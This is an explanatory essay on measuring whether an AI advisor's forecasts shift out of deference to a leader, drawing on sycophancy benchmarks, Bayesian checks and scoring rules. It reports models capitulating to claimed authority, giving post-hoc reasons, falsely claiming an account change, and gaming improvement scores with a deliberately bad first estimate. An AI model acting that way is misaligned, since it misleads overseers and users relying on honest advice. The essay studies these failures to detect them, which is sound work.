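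The wording of a question can also reveal the president's view. An advisor asked "How should we explain to parliament that the ceasefire will hold?" can infer what he expects, or at least what he wants to say. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models with questions that assumed a position without giving evidence for it. The models shifted towards that position, most strongly when the wording was a command. Explicitly instructing them not to be sycophantic sometimes made the shift larger, so staff should rewrite the question rather than tell the advisor to ignore its slant.

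A simple check is to ask some copies of the AI for the chance that the ceasefire will last 90 days and others for the chance that it will collapse within 90 days. The two average answers should add up to 100%. If they are 41% and 70%, the wording has changed at least one of them.

Even a number in the question can influence the estimate. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), an irrelevant number typically had no effect on the answers that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave to general-knowledge questions. When the question was about an invented quantity, changing the number changed the model's answers by almost as much, which may have been reasonable because the model had no other information. An advisor knows something about the opposing army's guns but not the exact count, a case the experiment did not cover. If the president's estimate is 80, staff should ask the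 advisor how many guns there are rather than whether there are more than 80.

Staff can check for clues to the president's view that they missed by giving the prompt to a separate copy of the advisor and asking it to guess his view. If it guesses right more often over many questions than a copy that sees only neutral versions of them, something in the prompts reveals his view. The advisor may not have used that clue in its estimate, so staff would then need to remove the suspected wording and see whether the estimate changes.

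## How can a single revision be judged before the outcome is known?

The president's staff have the advisor's independent estimate, 30%, and its revised estimate, 63%, and the ceasefire has 89 days left to run. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for calling such a change sycophantic: the user expresses a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the move comes at the expense of the model's own judgment. The transcript establishes the first two. The third depends on what caused the move, and the advisor could give the same answer whether it had weighed the president's view or given in to it.

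With an AI advisor, staff can look for the cause by experiment. They can copy the conversation as it stood when the advisor said 30%, change one thing about what the president says next, and see what estimate the advisor reaches. They need several copies of each version because some models' answers vary a lot from run to run. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) gave three small open models each prompt three times. Llama 3.1 8B's probability estimates for the same prompt had a typical spread of 11.6 points, while Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each gave the same figure all three times for at least half the prompts. With a spread like Llama's, two runs of the same version would differ by about 16 points, nearly the gap between 46% and 63%. The average of 15 copies would have a spread of 3 points.

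### Swapping the source

In a source swap, staff give some copies of the advisor the president's exact words but attribute them to someone else. Suppose the copies average 63% when the president says the ceasefire will last and 33% when a stranger says it. That gap may reflect private information rather than capitulation, because the president may have spoken to the opposing commander and the stranger hasn't. A fairer test attributes the words to someone who knows what the president knows but has no power over the advisor, such as an interpreter who listened to all his calls and has read the same intelligence. If the copies average 46% for the interpreter, the advisor has given the interpreter's words a likelihood ratio of 2 and the president's a ratio of 4, a difference that private information can't explain.

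The president's experience might explain some of the revision, if he has a record of judging commanders well. He can also make his prediction come true by sending monitors, so staff should tell every copy of the advisor the same thing about what he has decided. But the interpreter's optimism is better evidence than the president's, because the interpreter's reputation doesn't depend on the ceasefire. Staff should also say that the interpreter reached this view independently, or the advisor may reasonably assume that it came from the president.

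A source swap detects only favouritism. If the right answer is 46% but the advisor moves to 63% whether the view comes from the leader or the interpreter, it has overrated both, and the swap does not reveal the error.

BASIL compares how a model responds to the user's opinion with how it responds to the same opinion from a stranger. In the May 2026 version, Atwell and colleagues tested models on how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. For a negotiation, the evidence might be that both speakers are willing to compromise, and the model estimates the chance of a deal under three conditions. In the first, the researchers give no opinion and ask the model to suppose that the evidence is true. In the second, they tell it that someone with a common first name believes there will be a deal because of that evidence. In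 the third, they present the same belief as the user's by starting the sentence with "I believe".

They measure each shift in *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds. The extra shift that comes from the user being the speaker is

log(odds after the user's opinion) − log(odds after the third party's opinion).

The advisor's move from 30% to 63% multiplied its odds by 4, a shift of 1.39 in natural log-odds. The next table gives the average shifts when the models answered each question once. The last column shows what an estimate of 30% after the third party's opinion would become with the extra shift.

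| Model | Shift from no opinion to a third party's | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | 30% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 58% |

All six models favoured the user, though the effect was tiny for the first two. The size of the effect also depends on how one asks. When Atwell and colleagues let the models' answers vary and asked each question five times, the extra shift fell to 0.350 for Llama 3.2 1B and rose to 0.115 for Haiku.

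The users in these prompts did not claim to have better information than the strangers, so the extra shift is hard to defend. If the user were a president, the same measurement would include both deference and a reasonable allowance for what he may have heard, and the interpreter would be needed to tell them apart.

The shifts in the second column are less reliable because the wording changes along with the speaker. The evidence is presented as an established fact when there is no opinion, but only as the speaker's reason in the other two conditions. A sensible model should be a little less sure of something a stranger merely asserts, which may be why a stranger's support seemed to make two of the models less confident. The comparison between stranger and user doesn't have this problem because only the speaker changes.

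### Reversing the leader's view

Staff can also tell some copies of the advisor that the president expects the ceasefire to collapse. If his view deserves the same weight either way, the advisor's estimate that the ceasefire will hold should rise from 30% to 63% when he is optimistic and fall to 10% when he is pessimistic. The rise is 33 points and the fall is only 20, but the odds change by a factor of 4 in both cases.

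An advisor may have good reason to respond more to one view than to the other. For example, it should respond more to the cheerful president's rare pessimism than to his usual optimism, and the reverse would be a bad sign.

Staff can test the rise to 63% even without a record of how often he is right, as long as they know how often he is optimistic. Before he speaks, the advisor's possible revised estimates have to average 30%. If it expects him to predict success half the time, its estimate after hearing him do so can't be above 60%, because 0.5 × 60% already accounts for the whole 30%. For the cheerful president, who predicts success in 83% of such cases, the limit is

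30% / 0.83 ≈ 36%.

A revision to 63% would be too large if the leader had only stated his view, however good his private information usually was. This limit doesn't apply if he also reports a new fact, which the advisor has to weigh separately.

Reversing the leader's view can also show that the advisor isn't treating it simply as evidence. Suppose the advisor's original estimate was 30%, and its copies average 63% after hearing optimism and 40% after hearing pessimism. If the view were only evidence, some weighted average of those two figures would equal 30%, but both are higher. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.5 whichever way the leader leaned. His optimism then multiplied them by another 1.6, while his pessimism divided them by 1.6. Staff who tested only the optimistic version would have attributed the whole fourfold increase to his view.

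Guo and Cui demonstrated this problem with simulated data in which they knew the true causes. When they applied pressure in only one direction, they could not separate the effect of following the pressure from a shift that any message would have caused. Several models in Wang's audit study shifted mostly in one direction, raising their figures for some challengers and almost never lowering them. A reconsideration control can also reveal a general upward drift, but not one that starts only when someone important speaks.

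*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the averaging principle to many questions. It fits a straight line that predicts a model's revisions from its first estimates. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls entrenchment. If an advisor always gave in to an optimistic president, its revisions would tend to have a negative slope, because an estimate of 30% has further to rise than one of 80%. Staff can calculate the score before outcomes are known, but they can't use it to judge whether a particular revision was too large.

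### Removing the reason

Suppose the advisor explains that it moved from 30% to 63% because the opposing commander has pulled back his artillery, which the president mentioned and satellite images confirmed. Staff can give some copies of the advisor the president's view without the artillery report, and others the report without his view. The different results this could produce are all compatible with the advisor's move.

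| President's view alone | Artillery report alone | Both | What moved the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 63% | The report |
| 63% | 30% | 63% | The president's view |
| 46% | 46% | 63% | Each doubled the odds |
| 63% | 63% | 63% | Either was enough |

In the second row, the advisor's explanation is false, even though everything it said about the artillery is true. In the third row, the advisor counts the pullback twice if that is the president's only reason for confidence, and it should then have stopped at 46%. The 46% in the first column could still be right, since the president gave no reason there.

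Sometimes the advisor justifies its revision with a new reading of the old field reports. Staff can give that argument to fresh copies of the advisor that have the reports but haven't heard the president's view. If their estimates stay at 30%, the argument probably didn't persuade the original advisor either. If their estimates rise to 63%, the argument does persuade this model, but it may still be a bad argument.

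Guo and Cui's BeliefScope crosses evidence with pressure in the same way. They wrote 36 scenarios in 12 fields, from medicine to public policy. One is about whether to give antibiotics to a patient whose symptoms could be viral or bacterial. The evidence is a laboratory culture that grows harmful bacteria, and the pressure comes from a clinic director who wants antibiotics prescribed before a holiday closure. Matching control messages mention the file without adding a finding, or the director without adding a demand. The evidence and pressure favour the claim in half the scenarios and oppose it in the other half.

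The models answered with a probability, a verdict (support, oppose or uncertain) or a recommended action. For verdicts and actions, the score is the share of comparisons in which the answer moved in the direction of the evidence or pressure, minus the share in which it moved the other way. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Response | Qwen: evidence | Qwen: pressure | Llama: evidence | Llama: pressure |
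|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict (−1 to 1) | 0.35* | 0.12* | 0.20* | 0.02 |
| Recommended action (−1 to 1) | −0.04 | 0.18* | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Probability (points) | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −8.6* |

Qwen's verdicts responded more to evidence than to pressure, but its recommendations responded to pressure and showed no clear response to evidence. An advisor might likewise keep its estimate at 30% but change what it recommends about the monitors, which staff would miss if they checked only the estimate.

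Llama's probabilities moved against the pressure. If an advisor dropped its estimate from 30% to 20% whenever the president sounded hopeful, the president would still be influencing it. In a smaller test with 12 scenarios, telling Gemma to resist pressure had a similar effect. Its movement in the requested direction fell by 9 points, but its total movement in both directions grew by 7. Telling it to resist pressure and also to update on real evidence worked better, raising its response to evidence under pressure by 23 points, though the interval ran from 11 to 44.

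The control message can also hide the effect of pressure. In a separate run with Qwen, pressure had a score of 0.26 on recommended actions when the director's control message only asked to see the final decision. When the message also asked the panel to base its decision on the materials, the score was −0.04. The added request probably made the model more careful, so that message wasn't a neutral baseline. The president's control message should therefore be something like "send me the estimate when it is ready", with no encouragement to follow the evidence.

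BeliefScope defines pressure as a message that adds no relevant fact. That definition fits a director who mentions a holiday closure, although even she might know something relevant from examining the patient. For a president, staff should separate "I think it will last", which may carry information, from "I need it to last", which carries hardly any if they have already told every copy of the advisor what he has decided. If the advisor revises its advice as much after the second remark as after the first, the president's private information is a poor justification for either revision.

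### Checking the revision against earlier likelihoods

An advisor that has already gone to 63% can always name a likelihood ratio that fits. Staff should therefore ask before the president speaks how often he would predict success if the ceasefire were going to last, and how often if it were going to collapse. Suppose the advisor says 80% and 40%. Its revised estimate should then be

(0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) ≈ 46%,

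and it has overshot its own standard by 17 points.

In BASIL, a model states its first estimate of an outcome's probability, then how probable the evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Atwell and colleagues use these figures to calculate the revised estimate implied by Bayes' rule and compare it with the model's stated revision. Their *Bayesian error* is the typical gap between the two across many questions, calculated as a root mean square. They measure it first with no opinion in the prompt and then with one. An increase means that the opinion has made the model less consistent with its own figures.

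Even when the user gave no opinion, the six models' errors ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed Haiku's error only from 26.9 to 27.3 points, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 30.7 to 36.6. For models this inconsistent, a 17-point gap on one question is weak evidence that the model capitulated. Staff could run the same check with neutral evidence, such as a weather report that affects troop movements. If the advisor overshoots there too, it probably overreacts to new information in general, not just to the leader's view.

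Atwell and colleagues also report that sycophancy increases the error of models that have already moved too far. This follows from how they sorted the cases, because raising an estimate that is already above the target moves it further away.

A more serious problem for this use is that the Bayesian target leaves out the opinion. It allows for the evidence in the prompt and stays the same whether nobody, a stranger or the user has endorsed the conclusion. Suppose the artillery report has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the president's view, based on a separate telephone call, deserves another 2. The right answer is

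3/7 × 2 × 2 = 12/7, or 63%,

but BASIL's target would be 46%. An advisor that correctly said 63% would have an error of 17 points, and one that ignored the president would have none. To correct this, staff need one more pair of likelihoods, namely how often he would predict success in ceasefires that last and in those that collapse, *given that the artillery has gone*. If the pullback is all he knows, those two figures are equal and the target of 46% is right after all.

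The same omission affects the two training methods that come with BASIL. *BayesSFT* takes the 600 answers closest to the Bayesian target from those a model gave when no one had offered an opinion, and trains the model to give the same answers when the user or a third party has offered one. *BayesDPO* trains the model to prefer whichever of two possible estimates is closer to the target. Atwell and colleagues tried both methods on Llama 3.2 1B, and both reduced its Bayesian error.

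| Llama 3.2 1B | Shift from no opinion to a third party's | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | Total shift, no opinion to user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 | 0.776 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.696 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the favouritism, but largely by making the model more responsive to strangers. A source swap alone would have made the problem look almost solved. When the researchers sampled five answers per question, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before training (0.774 against 0.505), while BayesDPO still reduced it to 0.344. If either method worked perfectly, the advisor would treat the president's optimism as irrelevant, even on the day after he called the commander. To prevent this, the training examples would need to include some speakers whose opinions deserve weight,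 with targets that allow for it.

Likelihoods are also hard to elicit. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated psychology experiments on language models, and in one part 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model gives the evidence zero probability of appearing if the claim is false. If the advisor gave zero probability to the president predicting success before a collapse, Bayes' rule would take it to 100%, and its move to 63% would look too small. Staff could ask it to imagine 1,000 ceasefires that collapsed and estimate how many he would have been optimistic about beforehand, since zero would be hard to believe for any politician.

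A better advisor may still fail the check because of poor arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation. In one test, models had to identify invented classes of protein from a series of measurements, so they couldn't rely on remembered facts. But modern reasoning models could calculate the right probabilities exactly and stay consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they came close to the right probabilities even when no exact formula existed. So staff should let the advisor reason and calculate before interpreting a mismatch as deference.

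*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise found that larger and more capable models were more consistent. It measured consistency as the correlation between the revisions a model made and those its own likelihoods implied. A correlation can't show whether the revisions are the right size, because an advisor that always moved twice as far as it should, in log odds, could still score perfectly.

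The check shows only that the advisor is consistent, since an advisor that overrates presidents will also do so when it estimates likelihoods. Staff could ask what likelihoods it would give if the interpreter had made the same remark, or put the original question to a fresh copy that believes it works for another government. If that copy gives the president's remark a likelihood ratio of 2 and the original advisor gave it 4, staff need an explanation for the difference.

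### Putting the reason on record

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, requires American intelligence analysts to state whether a major judgment differs from earlier published analysis. The explanation can be short, but it must avoid boilerplate and make clear "how new information or different reasoning led to the judgments".

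Under this rule, a revision would fail if its explanation were "after further consideration of all relevant factors, the estimate is now 63%," but would pass if it were "the artillery pulled back on Tuesday, satellite images confirm it, and such pullbacks are four times as common before ceasefires that last." The directive also says that preference for a policy must not influence a judgment, so "the president is committed to this ceasefire" is a reason only if his commitment makes success more likely.

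The rule has two gaps that matter for an AI advisor. First, it covers only changes from published analysis, and a leader can influence a draft before publication, which is how the pessimistic draft on Vietnam in 1963 became an optimistic estimate. Staff should therefore treat the advisor's independent estimate as if it were published. Second, the directive's vocabulary is coarse. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the move to 63% would change the word, but a drift from 30% to 44% would not. To show such changes, the record needs to include the numerical estimates.

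ODNI also asks analysts, where appropriate, to identify indicators that would alter their judgments. When the advisor gives its 30% estimate, it could write that it would raise the estimate if a second brigade withdrew or the commander dismissed his deputy. A revision that cites one of these events is more credible than one that cites something the advisor had never mentioned. But private information is often unexpected, so a reason the advisor didn't list may still be good.

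The main weakness of written reasons is that the advisor can invent them afterwards. The models in Wang's audit study seldom mentioned the partner who had challenged them. Guo and Cui required a brief reason with every answer but based their main measures only on the answers, because a model can cite the evidence when something else also influenced its answer. Human analysts can do this too. The directive requires each agency to review its products, but a reviewer who reads a plausible explanation of the 63% cannot tell from the text whether the explanation came before or after the decision to agree with the president.

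A specific reason is still worth requiring because staff can remove it from a copy of the conversation and see whether the estimate stays at 63%. They can also compare the reason with what the advisor had read when it estimated 30%. If satellite images of the artillery pullback were already in the file that morning, the pullback is not new information, and the advisor has to explain why it mattered only after the president spoke.

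## How can revisions be scored once outcomes are known?

After the 90 days, the president's staff can score both of the advisor's estimates. If the ceasefire has held, the revision from 30% to 63% improved the Brier score by 0.35. If the ceasefire has collapsed, the revision worsened it by 0.31.

One such result is weak evidence about whether the revision was right. Even if 63% was exactly right, the move would worsen the score in 37 of every 100 ceasefires like this one. It would take about 34 such ceasefires before the average gain was twice its standard error. An average gain also doesn't show that the advisor moved by the right amount. Moving from 30% to 63% improves the average score whenever such ceasefires last more than 46.5% of the time, the midpoint of the two estimates, so an advisor that should have stopped at 50% would still show a gain.

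### Judging by the evidence or by the result

One objection to using outcomes at all, made by Shapira and colleagues, is that it would hold a model accountable for information it could not have used. Suppose the president's telephone call supported an estimate of 63%, and a month later a drunken soldier fired the shell that ended the ceasefire. The advisor could not have known about the soldier, so the revision was still right. Kent defended the Cuba estimate in much the same way.

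This standard requires a reviewer to decide what the evidence supported, and the reviewer may overrate the president just as the advisor did. If the evidence is secret, the reviewer may not be able to assess it at all. Results are then the only way to find out whether the president's unexplained confidence deserved any weight.

The two standards, evidence and outcome, conflict much less over many cases. If every revision was as large as the evidence supported, ceasefires that the advisor put at 63% should last about 63% of the time, even counting those broken by chance, for example by drunken soldiers. So staff can judge a single revision by its evidence, and use the record over many cases to check whether they and the advisor have been reading such evidence correctly.

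A good record doesn't prove that the advisor changed its advice for good reasons, since an advisor that always agrees with its president will score well whenever he is well informed.

### The weight that would have worked best

For each past case, staff need the independent estimate, the leader's view as a probability, and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. They then fit a straight line through the origin:

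outcome − independent estimate = w* × (leader's view − independent estimate) + error.

The slope w* is the warranted weight, calculated this time from results rather than from assumptions about each forecaster's errors. Writing a for the independent estimate, l for the leader's view and y for the outcome, the best-fitting slope is

w* = sum of (l − a)(y − a) / sum of (l − a)².

Suppose that in 100 cases the advisor said 30% and the president said 80%, and 46 of the ceasefires lasted. The slope is (0.46 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.32. If the advisor revised its estimate to 63% each time, it moved 33 of the 50 points, so the weight w it gave the president's view was 0.66, about twice the 0.32 justified by the outcomes.

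The same quantities show how much a revision improves the Brier score. The revised estimate is a + w(l − a), so the gain in one case is

(y − a)² − (y − a − w(l − a))² = 2w(l − a)(y − a) − w²(l − a)².

If the advisor gives the same weight every time, averaging over all cases gives

average gain = D × (2·w·w* − w²),

where D is the average squared distance between the leader's view and the independent estimate. The gain is largest when w equals w*, and it stays positive until w reaches twice w*. The next table assumes a warranted weight of 0.15 and a typical distance of 40 points, so D is 0.16.

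| Given weight | 2·w·w* − w² | Average Brier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0020 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0036 |
| 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.0020 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −0.1800 | −0.0288 |

An advisor that gives the president's view a weight of 0.25 when it should give 0.15 moves two-thirds too far. Hearing the view still makes its advice more accurate, and its developer could truthfully advertise the improvement. An advisor that gives too little weight, 0.05, gains the same amount, so the gain alone can't show whether an advisor gives the view too much weight or too little. At a weight of 0.60, hearing the view makes the advice less accurate, and the loss is eight times the largest possible gain. Staff should therefore report the gain and also compare the weight the advisor gives with the weight it should give.

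The line goes through the origin because when the leader agrees with the advisor, the advisor has no different estimate to move towards. Fitting the line this way can make the leader's views look more informative than they are. Suppose the advisor gives each of a set of ceasefires a 30% chance of lasting, 40% of them last, and the president says 80% for every one. His remark carries no information, but the slope is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20, because moving towards any optimist would correct the advisor's pessimism. Staff should first check whether the advisor's independent estimates are calibrated, and they should include cases where the president was more pessimistic than the advisor.

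Random variation in the advisor's answers has a similar effect. In the example above, if the independent estimate has a spread of 11.6 points from run to run, as Llama 3.1's did in Guo and Cui's tests, a leader who knows nothing will appear to deserve a weight of about 0.08. Moving towards his view helps only because it cancels some of the noise. Averaging the answers of 15 copies of the advisor for the first estimate would remove nearly all of this effect.

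An advisor can also give the leader's view the right weight on average while overweighting it in some cases and underweighting it in others. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose the president's bare remarks deserve a weight of 0.05, his remarks after a call to the commander deserve 0.45, and each kind makes up half the cases. An advisor that always gives 0.25 has the right average but gets about three-fifths of the gain available to one that distinguishes them. Staff can detect this by fitting separate lines to the cases where the president gave a reason and the cases where he didn't.

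### Errors that the revision predicts

Often the president says only "it will last" and gives no probability. Staff can then compare the advisor's errors with its past revisions. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. The errors in an efficient forecast should be uncorrelated with past revisions, because a forecaster who could predict the error from the last revision should have revised differently.

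If the advisor raises its estimate by 33 points each time, and the revised estimates turn out to be 17 points too high on average, the slope of the error on the revision is −17/33, or about −0.52, so roughly half of each revision was unjustified. When the leader's view is a number, this slope equals w*/w − 1, where w is the weight the advisor gave that view and w* is the weight it warranted. If the warranted weight was 0.15, the slope would be −0.40 for an advisor that gave 0.25, and +2 for one that gave 0.05, which should have moved three times as far. The test can't assess an advisor that never revises its estimates.

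Nordhaus also tested whether one revision predicts the next. In forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. Forecasters who had just raised a forecast tended to raise it again, apparently because they had taken in the news too slowly. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, thought the pattern fitted forecasters who disliked looking inconsistent and so avoided large, rapid changes. They also saw possible signs of forecasters drifting towards a consensus.

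An advisor might drift towards its president's view in the same way. Suppose its estimate that a ceasefire will last rises from 30% to 41%, 50%, 57% and 63% over four weeks, while the president repeats himself and the field reports stay the same. The first increase may be legitimate. By the second week his view is old information, and an advisor that could foresee reaching 63% should have moved there at once or not at all. It may have been slow to accept good evidence or may have gradually given in to him. Outcomes can distinguish between these explanations. If ceasefires with this history last 63% of the time, the advisor was slow, and if they last 41% of the time, it should have stopped after the first week.

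But a long run of small moves towards the leader's view can be rational. If an advisor gives a ceasefire a 30% chance of lasting 90 days and thinks the danger of collapse is the same every day, it should raise the estimate a little after each quiet day, reaching 55% after 45 of them. An optimistic president would see the estimate move steadily towards his view. If fighting resumes, the estimate falls to zero. The small rises and the rare large falls balance over many ceasefires, so staff who looked only at the ceasefires that lasted would wrongly conclude that the advisor was deferring to the president.

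### How much an estimate should move

An advisor's estimates can also swing back and forth with the president's mood. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) give a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure the *uncertainty* of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty, so an advisor who keeps changing their estimate should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

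The first president in the earlier examples shows how this works. He moves the advisor from 30% to about 63% with a chance of 0.38, and to about 10% with a chance of 0.62. The average movement is

0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203² ≈ 0.067.

Uncertainty starts at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and falls to 0.143 on average, which is also a reduction of 0.067.

Suppose the advisor raises its forecast from 30% to 63% whenever the president is cheerful and lowers it back to 30% whenever he is gloomy. Each change adds 0.11 of movement, and a rise followed by a fall leaves the forecast no nearer to certainty. The total movement of a forecast that starts at 30% should average 0.21, including the final jump to 0% or 100%. This advisor reaches 0.22 after two changes.

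Still, a single forecast can move a lot by chance. Under the stricter of two general limits in Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, staff would need to see about twenty such changes in one ceasefire forecast before they could reject rational updating at the 5% level, so it is better to pool many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 resolved forecasts that started at 30%.

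Between 2011 and 2014, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others, so the excess seems to be a stable habit. An AI advisor with an excess of 20% would match the average forecaster on this measure.

The test mainly detects a pull towards 50%. It would miss an advisor that always went from 50% to 75%, although that is an obvious error. It can also miss a pull towards a president who says 80%, because the pull adds unjustified movement when the advisor starts at 30% and unjustified certainty when it starts at 60%, and the two can cancel. Augenblick and Rabin note that one can test for a pull towards another fixed point if one knows where it is. Staff know the president's view, so they can multiply each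 *later* revision by the distance that remained between the estimate and his view. If he and the reports have added nothing that favours his side, the average should be about zero.

Scores for language models also need a correction for noise, because random variation between answers is counted as movement. A spread of 11.6 points adds about 0.027 to each measured change, which is large compared with 0.067. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied both this test and the martingale score to language-model agents, and used each agent's previous estimate to correct the score for this noise.

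### Conceding to the right people

An advisor should move further toward the leader's view when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured how well seven language models do this. They gave each model about 1,860 exam questions and kept those on which it gave the same answer four times. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer if the model's was right, and the right answer if the model's was wrong, using the same words in both cases. The user simply disagreed, claimed authority ("I work in this field"), repeated the answer or cited a textbook. This gave about 23,000 conversations.

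The analysis comes from *signal detection theory*, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and the false-alarm rate F, the share in which it concedes to one who is wrong. A function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

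d′ = z(H) − z(F), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the model concedes readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to concede. Three imaginary advisors can have the same d′ but differ greatly in how readily they concede.

| Concedes when the leader is right | Concedes when he is wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
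| 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| 84% | 84% | 0 | −1 |

The last advisor corrects as many of its mistakes as the second, but only because it agrees with nearly everyone.

The next table gives the real models' results when the user claimed authority, the kind of pressure closest to a leader's.

| Model | Conceded to a right user | Conceded to a wrong user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 56% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
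| GPT-6 Luna | 61% | 7% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% | 62% | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88% | 66% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 90% | 75% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 82% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 97% | too close to 100% to estimate | too close to 100% to estimate |

Across all four kinds of pressure, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and the Ministral and DeepSeek models stayed below 0.9. When the user only asked Llama to double-check, it changed 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure caused nearly all of its concessions.

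Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede, and it made the Ministral models and DeepSeek worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could distinguish real books from invented ones could have done better than usual. DeepSeek conceded to 97% of users who cited an invented book and 93% of those who cited a real one. Stronger wording, such as "I'm one of the recognised authorities on this subject", did not help the user much. The GPT-6 models conceded less often to strong statements than to mild ones.

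Which of these models would serve a president best depends partly on how often he is right when he disagrees with his advisor. Suppose they disagree 100 times and he is right 20 times. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Luna Pro would correct 11 mistakes and give up 4 correct answers, while DeepSeek would correct 18 and give up 66. If he is right 80 times, Luna Pro would correct 44 and give up 1, while DeepSeek would correct 74 and give up 16, ending up with more correct answers than Luna Pro. An advisor with good discrimination can still be too reluctant to change its advice for a leader who is usually right, so it should concede more readily as his record improves.

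Basta and colleagues then tried to improve discrimination with an instruction. They told three models to treat insistence, claimed expertise and reports of agreement as reasons to recheck their answers, and to change an answer only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. These are the results for claimed authority.

| Model | Right user: before → after | Wrong user: before → after |
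|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 61% → 32% | 7% → 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 38% | 97% → 11% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 88% → 87% | 62% → 78% |

GPT-6 Luna and Llama became less likely to concede to anyone, much like the models in the training experiments described earlier. Discrimination (d′) clearly improved only for Llama, and part of that gain arose because Llama had previously conceded to everyone. GPT-6 Luna's d′ did not improve under any kind of pressure and fell under plain disagreement.

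The instruction also told models to accept "facts that only the user could know about their own situation". This exception might cover a president's private information, but it might also cover claims he invents and presents as private information. The test questions had public answers, so the experiment can't show how models would use the exception.

In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never broke this rule in 960 unverified conversations each, including Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer. Ministral 3B mostly broke it for users who claimed authority. Ministral 8B falsely told a fifth of the verified users that it had changed the address. So an advisor's concessions on estimates may not predict what it will do. But a clear rule probably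 helped the models, and there is no rule for when to withdraw monitors.

The d′ values also have weaknesses. The questions a model got wrong may have been harder than those it got right, so it may have conceded more readily on them because it was less sure, regardless of how it judged the user's correction. The study also counted only complete changes of answer, as the earlier quizzes did. For estimates, staff could adapt the idea by comparing how much weight the advisor gave the president's view when he turned out to be right and when he turned out to be wrong. If the president is always the more optimistic, and the advisor moves halfway to his view for ceasefires that last but only a fifth of the way for those that collapse, it has some ability to tell when he is right.

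### Scores that an advisor can inflate

Training an advisor to maximize its improvement after hearing the leader may teach it to give a bad first estimate. Suppose its honest estimates are 30% before the leader speaks and 46% afterwards. If 46% is right, moving from 30% to 46% improves its expected Brier score by 0.16² = 0.026. Starting at 0% instead would increase the improvement to 0.46² = 0.21, about eight times as much, but would give the leader a worthless first estimate.

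The economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rules*, which some prediction markets use, also pay for improvement. Each participant earns the score of their own estimate minus the score of the previous one. This works because someone else usually made the previous estimate. An advisor that made both would earn one payment for improving on a starting figure, such as 50%, and another for improving on its own first estimate. The first estimate's score cancels out of the total, so the advisor loses nothing by getting that estimate wrong.

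Staff should instead add the two Brier scores, so that the advisor does best by being honest both times. The gain is still useful to calculate, but staff should not reward the advisor for it.

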